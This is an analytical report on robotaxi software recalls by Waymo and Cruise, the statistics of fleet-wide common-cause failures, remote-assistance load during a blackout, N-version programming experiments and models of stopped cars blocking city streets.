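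NHTSA checks that each report includes these parts. Waymo filed its first recall in February 2024, and a day later NHTSA sent a letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), requiring the company to name the components involved and explain how it had decided which cars to include. Waymo sent an amended report two days later. A company that issues a recall must also file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

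Cruise and Waymo reported that 100 percent of the cars they recalled had the defect. A carmaker that recalls 10,000 cars over a bad batch of bolts may expect to find the bolts in only a few hundred, but a software defect is in every car that runs the faulty version. The companies looked up which cars had run that version, and because a fleet normally runs only one or two versions, the recalls usually covered all the driverless cars. The exceptions were due to differences in what the cars could do. For example, Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones left out cars that could not drive on freeways without a driver.

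The reports are weaker on causes. The companies usually left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty or marked it "NR", for not reported. Some explained the cause elsewhere in the report, but outsiders don't have the logs to check these explanations.

### Two cars and one pickup in Phoenix

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup backwards, driving straight along a center turn lane. The pickup trailed at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

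A towed vehicle normally follows directly behind the one pulling it. This pickup was facing backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were trailing. They were turned to one side, which kept the pickup at an angle to the truck. Waymo's software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. The company didn't say what the prediction was, but it may have been that the pickup would follow the truck along the turn lane, leaving the travel lane clear.

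Two human drivers could have made the same mistake, but their errors would have been closer to independent. Suppose one driver in a hundred would misjudge a pickup towed like this. If one driver hits it, the next still has roughly a 99 percent chance of getting past, because they have different habits and a different level of attention. Their errors would still be partly related, because poor light or an odd-looking tow would affect both drivers, and the first crash is some evidence that this tow was hard to judge.

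The second Waymo car ran the same program as the first, so it would very likely make the same prediction if it approached in the same lane at a similar speed. After the first car hit the pickup, a second collision required only that another Waymo reach the tow truck before it left the road.

Waymo reported the collisions to the Phoenix police and the Arizona Department of Public Safety the same day and to NHTSA four days later, according to Waymo (2024). It began sending out corrected software on December 20 and had updated every car by January 12, 2024. Until then, some cars could still have made the same mistake. On February 7, after several conversations with NHTSA, the company's Safety Board decided to file a recall covering 444 cars, including the two that had hit the pickup.

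### Wrong predictions, a faulty map and conflicting rules

Cruise had made a similar error earlier that year. On March 23, 2023, one of its cars hit the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus left a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software predicted the rear section's movement as if the front were still moving forward, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed.

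Cruise had introduced this error in a software release ten weeks before the crash and updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. Cruise called the crash a fender-bender and said nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press's *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023).

Cruise's first recall, in August 2022, also involved a prediction. On June 3, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right and braked hard to avoid a head-on crash. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), police considered the other driver most at fault, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560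 driverless left turns.

Cruise still stopped its whole fleet from making these turns and shrank the area where the cars drove until it had new software. Cruise left the injuries out of its report. There were two, according to Reuters' *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (2022).

Waymo's second recall involved faults in both the map and the software. On May 21, 2024, a car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision. The map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The software gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting it. The pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Waymo addressed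 the first two conditions by updating the map and software in 672 cars by June 6.

Waymo's recall of May 2025 covered a broader weakness. Its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA had cited seven of these collisions in an investigation, and Waymo later reported the other nine. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It claimed that its new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which is more modest than Cruise's assurances that its crashes would not recur.

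The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a conflict between two rules. Waymo's cars are supposed to wait for a school bus with flashing lights, and also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that the rule about keeping clear predated the release and had not caused this behavior before. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method could easily have missed the problem.

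In the freeway recall of June 2026, Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the flood recall a month earlier, the software had detected water that might be too deep to cross, but on faster roads the cars could slow down without stopping, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

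Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, 2026, one of which again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a May 8 crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic, described in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car news site AutoSpies. The Waymo stopped when an officer signaled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The software apparently stopped applying the officer's order once the officer was hidden. Cruise's software made the opposite error in 2023, when it kept treating the hidden front of the bus as moving.

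### Ten recalls and what their size measures

The table leaves out two Cruise recalls mentioned earlier, one of 950 systems after the dragging crash and one in 2024 for unexpected braking. The details of the two November 2026 recalls and the injury figures for Cruise come from news accounts. The rest comes from the companies' reports. The last column starts from the first event the company or news account cites.

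| Recall | Units | Trigger | Injuries | Time until every car had the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2022 | 80 | Left-turn crash, June 3, 2022 | 2 | 33 days |
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | Collision with an articulated bus, March 23, 2023 | None | 2 days |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two collisions with one towed pickup, December 11, 2023 | None | 32 days |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Collision with a utility pole, May 21, 2024 | None | 16 days |
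| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, from December 4, 2022 | None | Just over 2 years |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passing stopped school buses, from September 22, 2025 | None | 56 days |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Empty car on a flooded road, April 20, 2026 | None reported | Temporary limits the same day; permanent fix in development at filing |
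| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entering freeway construction zones, from April 11, 2026 | None reported | 79 days |
| Waymo, November 2026 (AutoSpies) | 4,488 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, October 1 to November 9, 2026 | None | Fix in development at filing |
| Waymo, November 2026 (AutoSpies) | 4,488 | Crash at an intersection directed by police, May 8, 2026 | Not stated | 182 days |

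The number of units in a recall shows how many cars could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances, but not how many did. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over floods and described a single event, involving one car. The recall over gates and chains covered less than a third as many cars but followed 16 collisions.

The recalls grew mainly because the fleet did. Waymo's latest recalls cover ten times as many cars as its first, but the number of cars recalled doesn't measure how serious a defect is. That comparison would require knowing how often each defect appeared per mile, and the Waymo reports give no mileage. Crash counts can mislead in the same way. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

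The times in the last column also need careful reading. A company can replace software across a fleet in days, as Cruise did after the bus collision, but first it has to notice the defect and decide that the defect needs a remedy. Waymo's school-bus fix took 12 days to install, and installation began more than six weeks after the first known violation.

### School buses after the update

Waymo finished installing the school-bus fix on November 17, 2025. Three days later, the Austin school district wrote that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Some of these incidents may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet. But the installation was complete by December 1, when a Waymo passed a bus that was loading students and had been stopped with its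 red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

Waymo's December 10 recall filing listed 12 citations related to the defect, the last from November 14. The school district's police had counted 20 citations by early December. Both figures could be right, because Waymo included only citations it had traced to this defect. It must then have attributed the December 1 case to something else or not yet determined the cause.

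More incidents followed in 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, six vehicles passed a stopped bus in Austin on January 12, including a Waymo that had stopped and then received a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The board was also aware of an incident on January 14, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on March 25, while children were boarding.

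These cases show that violations continued after the update, but the update may still have corrected the original error. On January 12, the car had stopped and requested help, so the failure was partly human. NHTSA's new inquiry, which covers 2,895 cars, is meant to distinguish between these possibilities. According to the agency's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, it will examine both the remedy and the causes of the later incidents.

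Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, but each car may still have become less likely to pass a bus, because the later period was longer and had more cars. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry.

According to The Straits Times, Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

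### Back into closed freeway lanes

The freeway fixes failed more clearly. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo imposed new limits the next day.

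Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone and police chased it. He recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighborhood.

Waymo updated the software in all its driverless cars between June 16 and June 29. The new version was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car if it might already be in one. The company wrote that it began returning to freeways on June 25, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. The dates may differ because Waymo started with a few cars before it opened freeway trips to riders.

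By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. On November 5, three of them drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that officers had to block its path with their cruisers.

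The DMV issued its freeway ban on November 11 and announced it on November 17. The agency said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things. Waymo's own nationwide suspension covered driverless trips, and the company said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

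It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones over the 37 days from April 11 to May 18, and AutoSpies reports 11 incidents over the 39 days from October 1 to November 9. But Waymo had more cars by the fall and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so its cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the later period and had fewer incidents per mile. Nobody outside the company can calculate that rate without the mileage. The DMV's decision doesn't depend on the rate, because several cars were still driving into places where people were working on the road.

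### Cars in flood water

Waymo described the event behind its flood recall in two sentences. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep, and "proceeded at reduced speed". Salado Creek in San Antonio then swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026). Waymo didn't mention this, or that another empty Waymo had needed to be pulled from high water in the same city on April 4.

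Waymo had no software fix ready. On April 20, the day the creek swept the car away, it changed its maps and weather limits to keep the whole fleet off fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA accepted the filing but required an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy.

The temporary limits did not solve the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Every car had been under the limits since April 20, but they applied only to faster roads, so a car could have driven into water on a slow residential street without violating them. Limits based on weather also depend on forecasts, and a street can flood before anyone has marked it on a map.

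Heavy rain reached San Francisco on Wednesday, November 18, a day after the DMV announced the freeway ban. One Waymo temporarily blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole streets, and another was disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo announced in its app at about 11 a.m. that service had stopped, and service was still suspended at 2:30 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reports that "several" cars stalled.

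The two cars may have failed in different ways. The one on Oak Street may have stopped because it detected the water, which was the aim of the flood recall, though it then obstructed others. The disabled car on Bayshore may have driven into water that was too deep, or the water may have risen around it. It is unclear whether Waymo had installed a permanent flood remedy by then.

Waymo paused service before the next storm. Mayor Lurie announced the pause on Sunday, November 22, after several days of talks, and said the city expected coastal flooding. It began at 4 a.m. on Monday. Waymo said it was helping to keep the streets clear for emergency crews and would resume service gradually as the weather improved.

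A precautionary pause avoids the main problem of November 18, when cars were already in floodwater before service stopped. It works even if the software still handles floods badly. But people lose the service during a storm, when walking or waiting for a bus is least attractive, and the company must decide before it knows how bad the flooding will be. A pause also can't help with a sudden event such as the 2025 blackout.

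### The record in Phoenix

The Phoenix cases in the recall reports are the two collisions with the pickup, the collision with the pole, and the six drives past closure signs. On November 16, 2026, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars sent three people to the hospital, according to Freedom Bunker. Nobody had established who was at fault, and two cars from one fleet can be in the same crash because a third driver hit them both, so there is no basis yet for attributing the crash to a shared defect.

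None of the recall reports describes a mass stall in Phoenix like those in San Francisco, but companies file these reports for defects that could cause harm such as a crash, so they might not cover a stall. Waymo, for example, filed no recall over the San Francisco blackout. Figures from that day became public because the CPUC asked for them, and Arizona has no such agency. A stall would also attract less attention in Phoenix, where the cars are spread more thinly.

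### How voluntary the recalls are

Waymo presents its recalls as responsible practice. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said of the school-bus recall that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The Phoenix pickup case supports him. Waymo reported two minor collisions to the police on the day they happened, began a fix within nine days and filed a public recall, even though it considered a repeat exceptionally unlikely. A human driver who bumped the pickup would have had much less reason to publish an account of the mistake.

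The companies call these recalls voluntary because NHTSA didn't order them, but the agency often influenced them. In 2022, Cruise wrote that it had agreed to file its first recall after NHTSA suggested this was the right way to inform the public. Waymo recalled its software over collisions with gates and chains a year after NHTSA began investigating them, and over school buses about two months after NHTSA opened an investigation. In its reports on the pickup and the pole, Waymo used language closer to legal duty than to choice, writing that it was filing to fulfill "relevant notification obligations".

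The public also often learns of a defect late. Waymo had already updated every affected car when it filed its first four recalls, and it had finished the update for gates and chains more than four months before filing. Unlike those notices, the flood and freeway recalls of 2026 could warn riders about a current danger, because Waymo filed them before it had finished a permanent fix.

A company that files a recall also decides whether to keep its cars driving in the meantime. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when students were traveling to and from school. The pause would have protected the students whether or not the update worked. Waymo refused, according to the district's police chief.

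## Calculations and models of fleets failing together

If each car in a fleet of 100 robotaxis stalls on 1 percent of nights, one car stalls per night on average. If the causes affect each car separately, as flat tires do, the nightly number is rarely far from one. Thirty-seven percent of nights have no stalled cars, another 37 percent have exactly one, and about one night in 290 has five or more. Ten or more cars would stall on about 1 night in 13 million, or once in some 36,000 years.

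Now suppose that the cars stall only when a shared server fails, which happens on 1 percent of nights. Each car still stalls on 1 percent of nights, and the average is still one stall per night. But the whole fleet stops on one night in 100, and no car stalls on the other nights.

These two fleets have the same average number of stalls, so the average can't be used to tell them apart, and a short trial could be misleading. The fleet with the shared server has a 74 percent chance of getting through a 30-night month without a stall. It would then look much better than the other fleet, which would have had about 30 stalls.

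### The beta-factor model

Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Reliability engineers often describe such a mixture with the beta-factor model, which they apply to equipment such as backup pumps and generators. It splits each component's chance of failure, p, into two parts. The independent part is (1 − β) × p. The common-cause part is β × p, and when it occurs, every component fails at once. Beta (β) is therefore the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the fleet of 100 cars, it has these effects:

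| Share of stalls with a common cause (β) | Chance of ten or more stalled cars in a night |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 13 million |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 100 |

If one stall in a hundred has a common cause, a night with ten or more stalled cars becomes about 1,300 times as likely, while the average number of stalled cars per night hardly changes. Making individual cars more reliable, for example by halving the number of flat tires, then does almost nothing to prevent such nights.

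β is hard to estimate for a real fleet. Seven percent of Cruise's retrievals followed a loss of service, but that figure doesn't show how many cars stalled together, so it isn't necessarily a β of 0.07. Common-cause nights are so rare that the estimate depends mostly on whether the period includes one.

The model also assumes that a common cause stops every car, but the 2025 blackout did not stop every Waymo in the area. If a disruption instead came one night in ten and gave each car a 10 percent chance of stalling, the fleet would still average one stall per night, but ten or more cars would stall about one night in 18. That is more often than with the shared server, although all 100 would almost never stall together.

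### How many agents a blackout could occupy

In the 2025 blackout, Waymo's remote assistance staff were the shared bottleneck. The number of requests is unpublished, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If they made all these crossings in the 217 minutes from 2:18 p.m., when firefighters set out for the burning substation, to 5:55 p.m., when Waymo suspended service, they averaged about 32 crossings per minute. If every crossing also needed an answer from an agent, the average number of busy agents would be the crossings per minute multiplied by the minutes each answer took. That is about 16 agents if an answer took 30 seconds, 32 if it took one minute, and 65 if it took two.

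For comparison, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide, according to McNamara's letter to Senator Markey and *Advice, not control* (2026), a post on Waymo's blog. Both sources come from Waymo, so they don't independently confirm each other, and both date from February 17, two months after the blackout. The 70 agents also served other cities. According to the letter, a request goes only to an agent certified for that type of request, so fewer than 70 could have answered any one type.

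The result depends heavily on when the crossings happened:

| Assumption | Requests per minute | Busy agents at 30 seconds | At 1 minute | At 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 crossings, evenly from noon to 11 p.m. | 11 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| 7,000 crossings, evenly from 2:18 to 5:55 p.m. | 32 | 16 | 32 | 65 |
| 3,500 crossings from 5:00 to 5:55 p.m. | 64 | 32 | 64 | 127 |

The middle row is probably too high as an average, because the 7,000 crossings cover the whole day and Waymo says its cars requested confirmation only occasionally. But it may be too low for the peak, because Waymo reported no surge in requests until about 5 p.m.

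In the last row, if each answer took two minutes, 70 agents could handle 35 requests per minute while 64 came in. After ten minutes nearly 290 cars would be waiting, and the next request would wait about eight minutes. The queue couldn't grow forever, because a car waiting at one signal doesn't reach the next and send another request. But by the ten-minute mark, more than a third of the 829 cars in the outage area would be standing still.

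Repeated requests would add to the load. Traffic at an intersection changes within seconds, so a late answer may no longer be useful. If a third of answers came too late and the cars had to send new requests, each crossing would take 1.5 requests on average. At one minute per request, the even load from 2:18 to 5:55 p.m. would then occupy 48 agents instead of 32. A longer queue would also make more answers late, adding more requests. This could cause the spiraling delays that Smith suspected, although Waymo hasn't said whether its cars repeated requests.

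The calculation suggests that the number of dark signals alone doesn't explain the backlog. If the cars had requested help at one crossing in ten, spread evenly from 2:18 to 5:55 p.m., six or seven agents could have kept up even at two minutes per answer. There must have been a sharp peak in requests, unusually slow answers, many requests about other things, or far fewer than 70 agents free. Transmission delay over long distances is an unlikely explanation. McNamara gave median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 for those abroad, which are negligible compared with a wait of several minutes.

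Growth can make a company more vulnerable to such a surge. When requests are independent, the number of busy agents typically varies by about the square root of its average. A company with an average of 25 busy agents would see swings of about five, or 20 percent. With an average of 400, the swings would be about 20, or 5 percent, so the company could manage on ordinary days with a proportionally smaller reserve. But a blackout affects all the cars in an area together, and a small reserve then runs out quickly. McNamara wrote that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved and that staffing will change accordingly. That makes sense for ordinary days, but it is safe in a blackout only if requests during blackouts fall too.

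A vehicle that doesn't need an answer from remote staff avoids the problem. Interiano, an executive at the driverless truck company Aurora, told Markey that the company's trucks must remain safe if remote staff don't respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. Pulling over is easier on a freeway with a shoulder than on a narrow city street with cars parked along both sides.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

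Adding servers and agents would not remove a shared defect like the one behind Waymo's two collisions with the towed pickup in Phoenix. A company could in principle use N-version programming, which means writing several programs for the same task, running them together and taking the majority answer. If three programs each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, at least two would fail together in only about 3 cases per million.

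In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple missile-defense program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked the results against a well-tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong.

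The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software research blog Shape of Code. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

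The overlap is even clearer in individual pairs of programs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed in all of those cases. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so chance alone would probably have produced at most one shared failure.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the possible arrangements. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

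The experiment was limited because most of the students had less than a year of professional experience and the longest program had 1,004 lines, far fewer than the software that drives a car. But the researchers pointed out that the student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the shared mistakes. They claimed only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

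*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Each of 23 AI models wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these 48 failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Writing the programs in different languages seems to have made almost no difference to which cases caused shared failures. Shape of Code counted 424 to 426 such cases within each language. There were only 429 across all the programs, so the programs in each language must have failed on nearly the same inputs.

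A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. Using different programs can therefore be worthwhile even when their failures are correlated.

The two studies differ on what caused the shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced most of them to weaknesses in the specification, which they had taken unchanged from the original experiment. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults in their programs came from the specification. Both could be right, since the students and the AI systems may have made mistakes for different reasons. If the specification is at fault, giving it to another team would not help.

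Robotaxi companies also share some hard problems. Cruise and Waymo developed their software separately, yet in 2023 Cruise's cars mispredicted the movement of the rear half of an articulated bus and Waymo's mispredicted the movement of the towed pickup. Two examples prove little, but failures may be less independent than one would hope, even with several companies in a city.

It is also unclear how voting would work in a car. Two programs can propose different safe paths around a cyclist, and a path halfway between them may not be safe. With two programs, the usual solution is to stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson described a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. A robotaxi that followed this rule would make fewer wrong moves but might stop more often in traffic.

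### Manhattan with thousands of stopped cars

The harm from a mass stoppage depends partly on where the cars stop. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) studied this for Manhattan in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*. They imagined a hacker disabling many ordinary internet-connected cars at once, but the calculation applies to anything that makes cars stop where they are.

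They began by simulating traffic on a straight three-lane road, where drivers followed one another and changed lanes to get around stopped cars. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of the runs, but that figure isn't a forecast, because the runs covered everything from no disabled cars to nothing but disabled cars. The road closed when stopped cars happened to line up across all the lanes, leaving no gap to drive through, and the amount of other traffic hardly mattered.

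The researchers could therefore replace the simulation with a formula. For a road with two lanes, the chance of a complete blockage is

1 − [1 − (s/L) × (2 − s/L)]^(n²)

where L is the length of the road, n is the number of stopped cars in each lane, and s is 14 meters, the gap that a driver needs to weave between two stopped cars. On a one-kilometer road, any given pair of stopped cars, one in each lane, has a 2.8 percent chance of being close enough to block it. With six in each lane there are 36 pairs, and the chance of a blockage is roughly 60 percent.

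Doubling a fleet could almost quadruple the number of two-lane roads it completely blocks, as long as few are blocked to begin with, because the number of pairs of cars grows with the square of the number of cars. SFMTA's warning that systemic risk grows with the number of robotaxis may therefore be an understatement.

Vivek and colleagues then used the formula to close streets at random on a map of Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometer of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, with no connected route across much of the city. That density is about a tenth of what the streets could hold bumper to bumper. Below about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95 percent of the street segments stayed open. But in one run, 2,500 stopped cars closed over 70 percent of the roads in the neighborhood just south of Central Park.

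San Francisco is well below the model's danger level for the whole city. Axios put Waymo's fleet there at about 1,000 cars at the time of the blackout, and the city has about twice Manhattan's land area. Even if every Waymo had stopped for good, the model would predict scattered blocked streets, which is closer to what happened than a city cut into pieces.

But several of the model's assumptions don't suit robotaxis. It places stopped cars at random along the streets, whereas Cruise cars bunched up at one corner and Waymo cars waited at intersections where the traffic lights were out. It also leaves out blockages at intersections, where one car can hold up traffic in two directions. These assumptions understate the local harm from a small fleet. Others overstate the harm. The formula treats every single-lane road as blocked once the density of stopped cars is above zero, even if no car has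 stopped on that road. It also assumes that stopped cars never move again, while nearly all the Waymos eventually drove on.

The formula also leaves out the traffic jam that builds up behind an obstacle. An ambulance stuck in that jam would be late even if an open route existed. In a separate simulation on a grid like Manhattan's, the researchers found that traffic slowed well before the stopped cars cut the city into disconnected parts. A follow-up, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), also simulated jams spreading from blocked vehicles across street grids.

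Vivek and colleagues suggested dividing connected cars among separate communication networks. If a city had 20 networks with 5 percent of the cars each, the failure of one would have less than a 10 percent chance of breaking up the street network. If each group of five cars in the fleet of 100 had its own server, and each server failed independently on 1 percent of nights, ten or more cars would stall about one night in 59, more often than with a single server. But 20 or more would stall only about one night in 23,000, and the whole fleet practically never. Separate servers replace rare large failures with more frequent small ones. They don't protect against a software error in all the cars or the failure of a power supply shared by all 20 servers.

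No detailed simulation of a mass robotaxi stoppage seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, despite the events in San Francisco. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which robotaxis or other autonomous machines got in the way. It recommends that cars choose places to stop that don't block lanes or ramps, but it doesn't calculate how much this would help. A realistic simulation would need the location and duration of each stop, which haven't been published.

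### What a good crash record can show

In his February 2026 letter, McNamara wrote that over Waymo's first 127 million driverless miles, its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 90 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week by the time of the letter, so the comparison covers only part of its driving to date.

This is real evidence of safety, because serious crashes are the outcome that matters most and 127 million miles is far more than any person drives in a lifetime. The shared software strengthens the evidence in one respect, since every car's miles help to test the same program. A shared defect that was injuring many people would raise the crash rate. However, the figure is Waymo's own, and a software update can change how the cars behave, so miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about a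 new one.

A crash rate is much less informative about a mass stoppage. The ambulance's 40-minute delay during the blackout would not affect Waymo's comparison, because it involved no crash.

Miles are also the wrong unit for a rare event that affects a whole city. A fleet can drive millions of miles between two earthquakes, and doubling the fleet doubles the miles without adding another earthquake to learn from. If citywide failures occur at random, a company that operates in a city for three years without one can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an average rate above one per year. An average of one every two or three years would still be quite possible, whether the company had driven a million miles or a hundred million.

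A very bad day can also be hard to see in a yearly average. If a faulty update made Waymo's serious crash rate ten times as high for one day before the company fixed it, the cars would be about as dangerous as human drivers that day. The average for the year would rise by only about 2.5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance variation.

More test driving helps only up to a point. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, or confirm the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. To estimate the risk of a simultaneous failure, a company would have to examine the systems and staff its cars share and test what happens when they fail, for example by cutting the connection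 to a server or flooding remote staff with simulated requests.

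## What one operator can command a whole fleet to do

The servers and data links that can make many robotaxis fail together also let a company send them all the same instruction. Waymo has used them to suspend service, make cars pull over, keep cars out of certain areas and off certain types of road, and install new software. These commands differ in how quickly they take effect and how much they leave to the car's software.

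### Commands that reach many cars

Suspending service is the fleet-wide command that changes the least, because dispatch stops assigning trips but the cars drive as they did before. During the November 2026 floods, Waymo paused service in San Francisco only, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Shortly before the pause, one car was idling in the middle of a road with a rider inside, and halting new trips does not move a car in that position.

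An order to pull over also reaches cars that are already driving. During the 2025 blackout, Waymo "directed our fleet to pull over and park appropriately" and then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Waymo didn't tell the CPUC how long it took to park all the cars. After the order, each car's ADS still has to find a space and drive there, and a car that is stuck at an intersection may be unable to comply.

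Waymo can close a type of road to its driverless cars almost at once. It stopped driverless freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin on November 11, 2026, the day California banned them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The last incident behind the ban had happened five days earlier, so deciding on the limit took much longer than carrying it out. The cars still choose their own speed, lane and gaps in traffic on the streets that remain open.

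A company can close a small area in the same way, as Waymo did in 2024 with the cul-de-sac beside the parking lot where its cars were honking. In California, emergency officials can now require this. Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area", but the cars may take longer to get out. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it changed its draft to match this wording after commenters objected that the draft demanded more than the law did. Even so, the agency says that cars already in the zone must leave, and that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if they don't.

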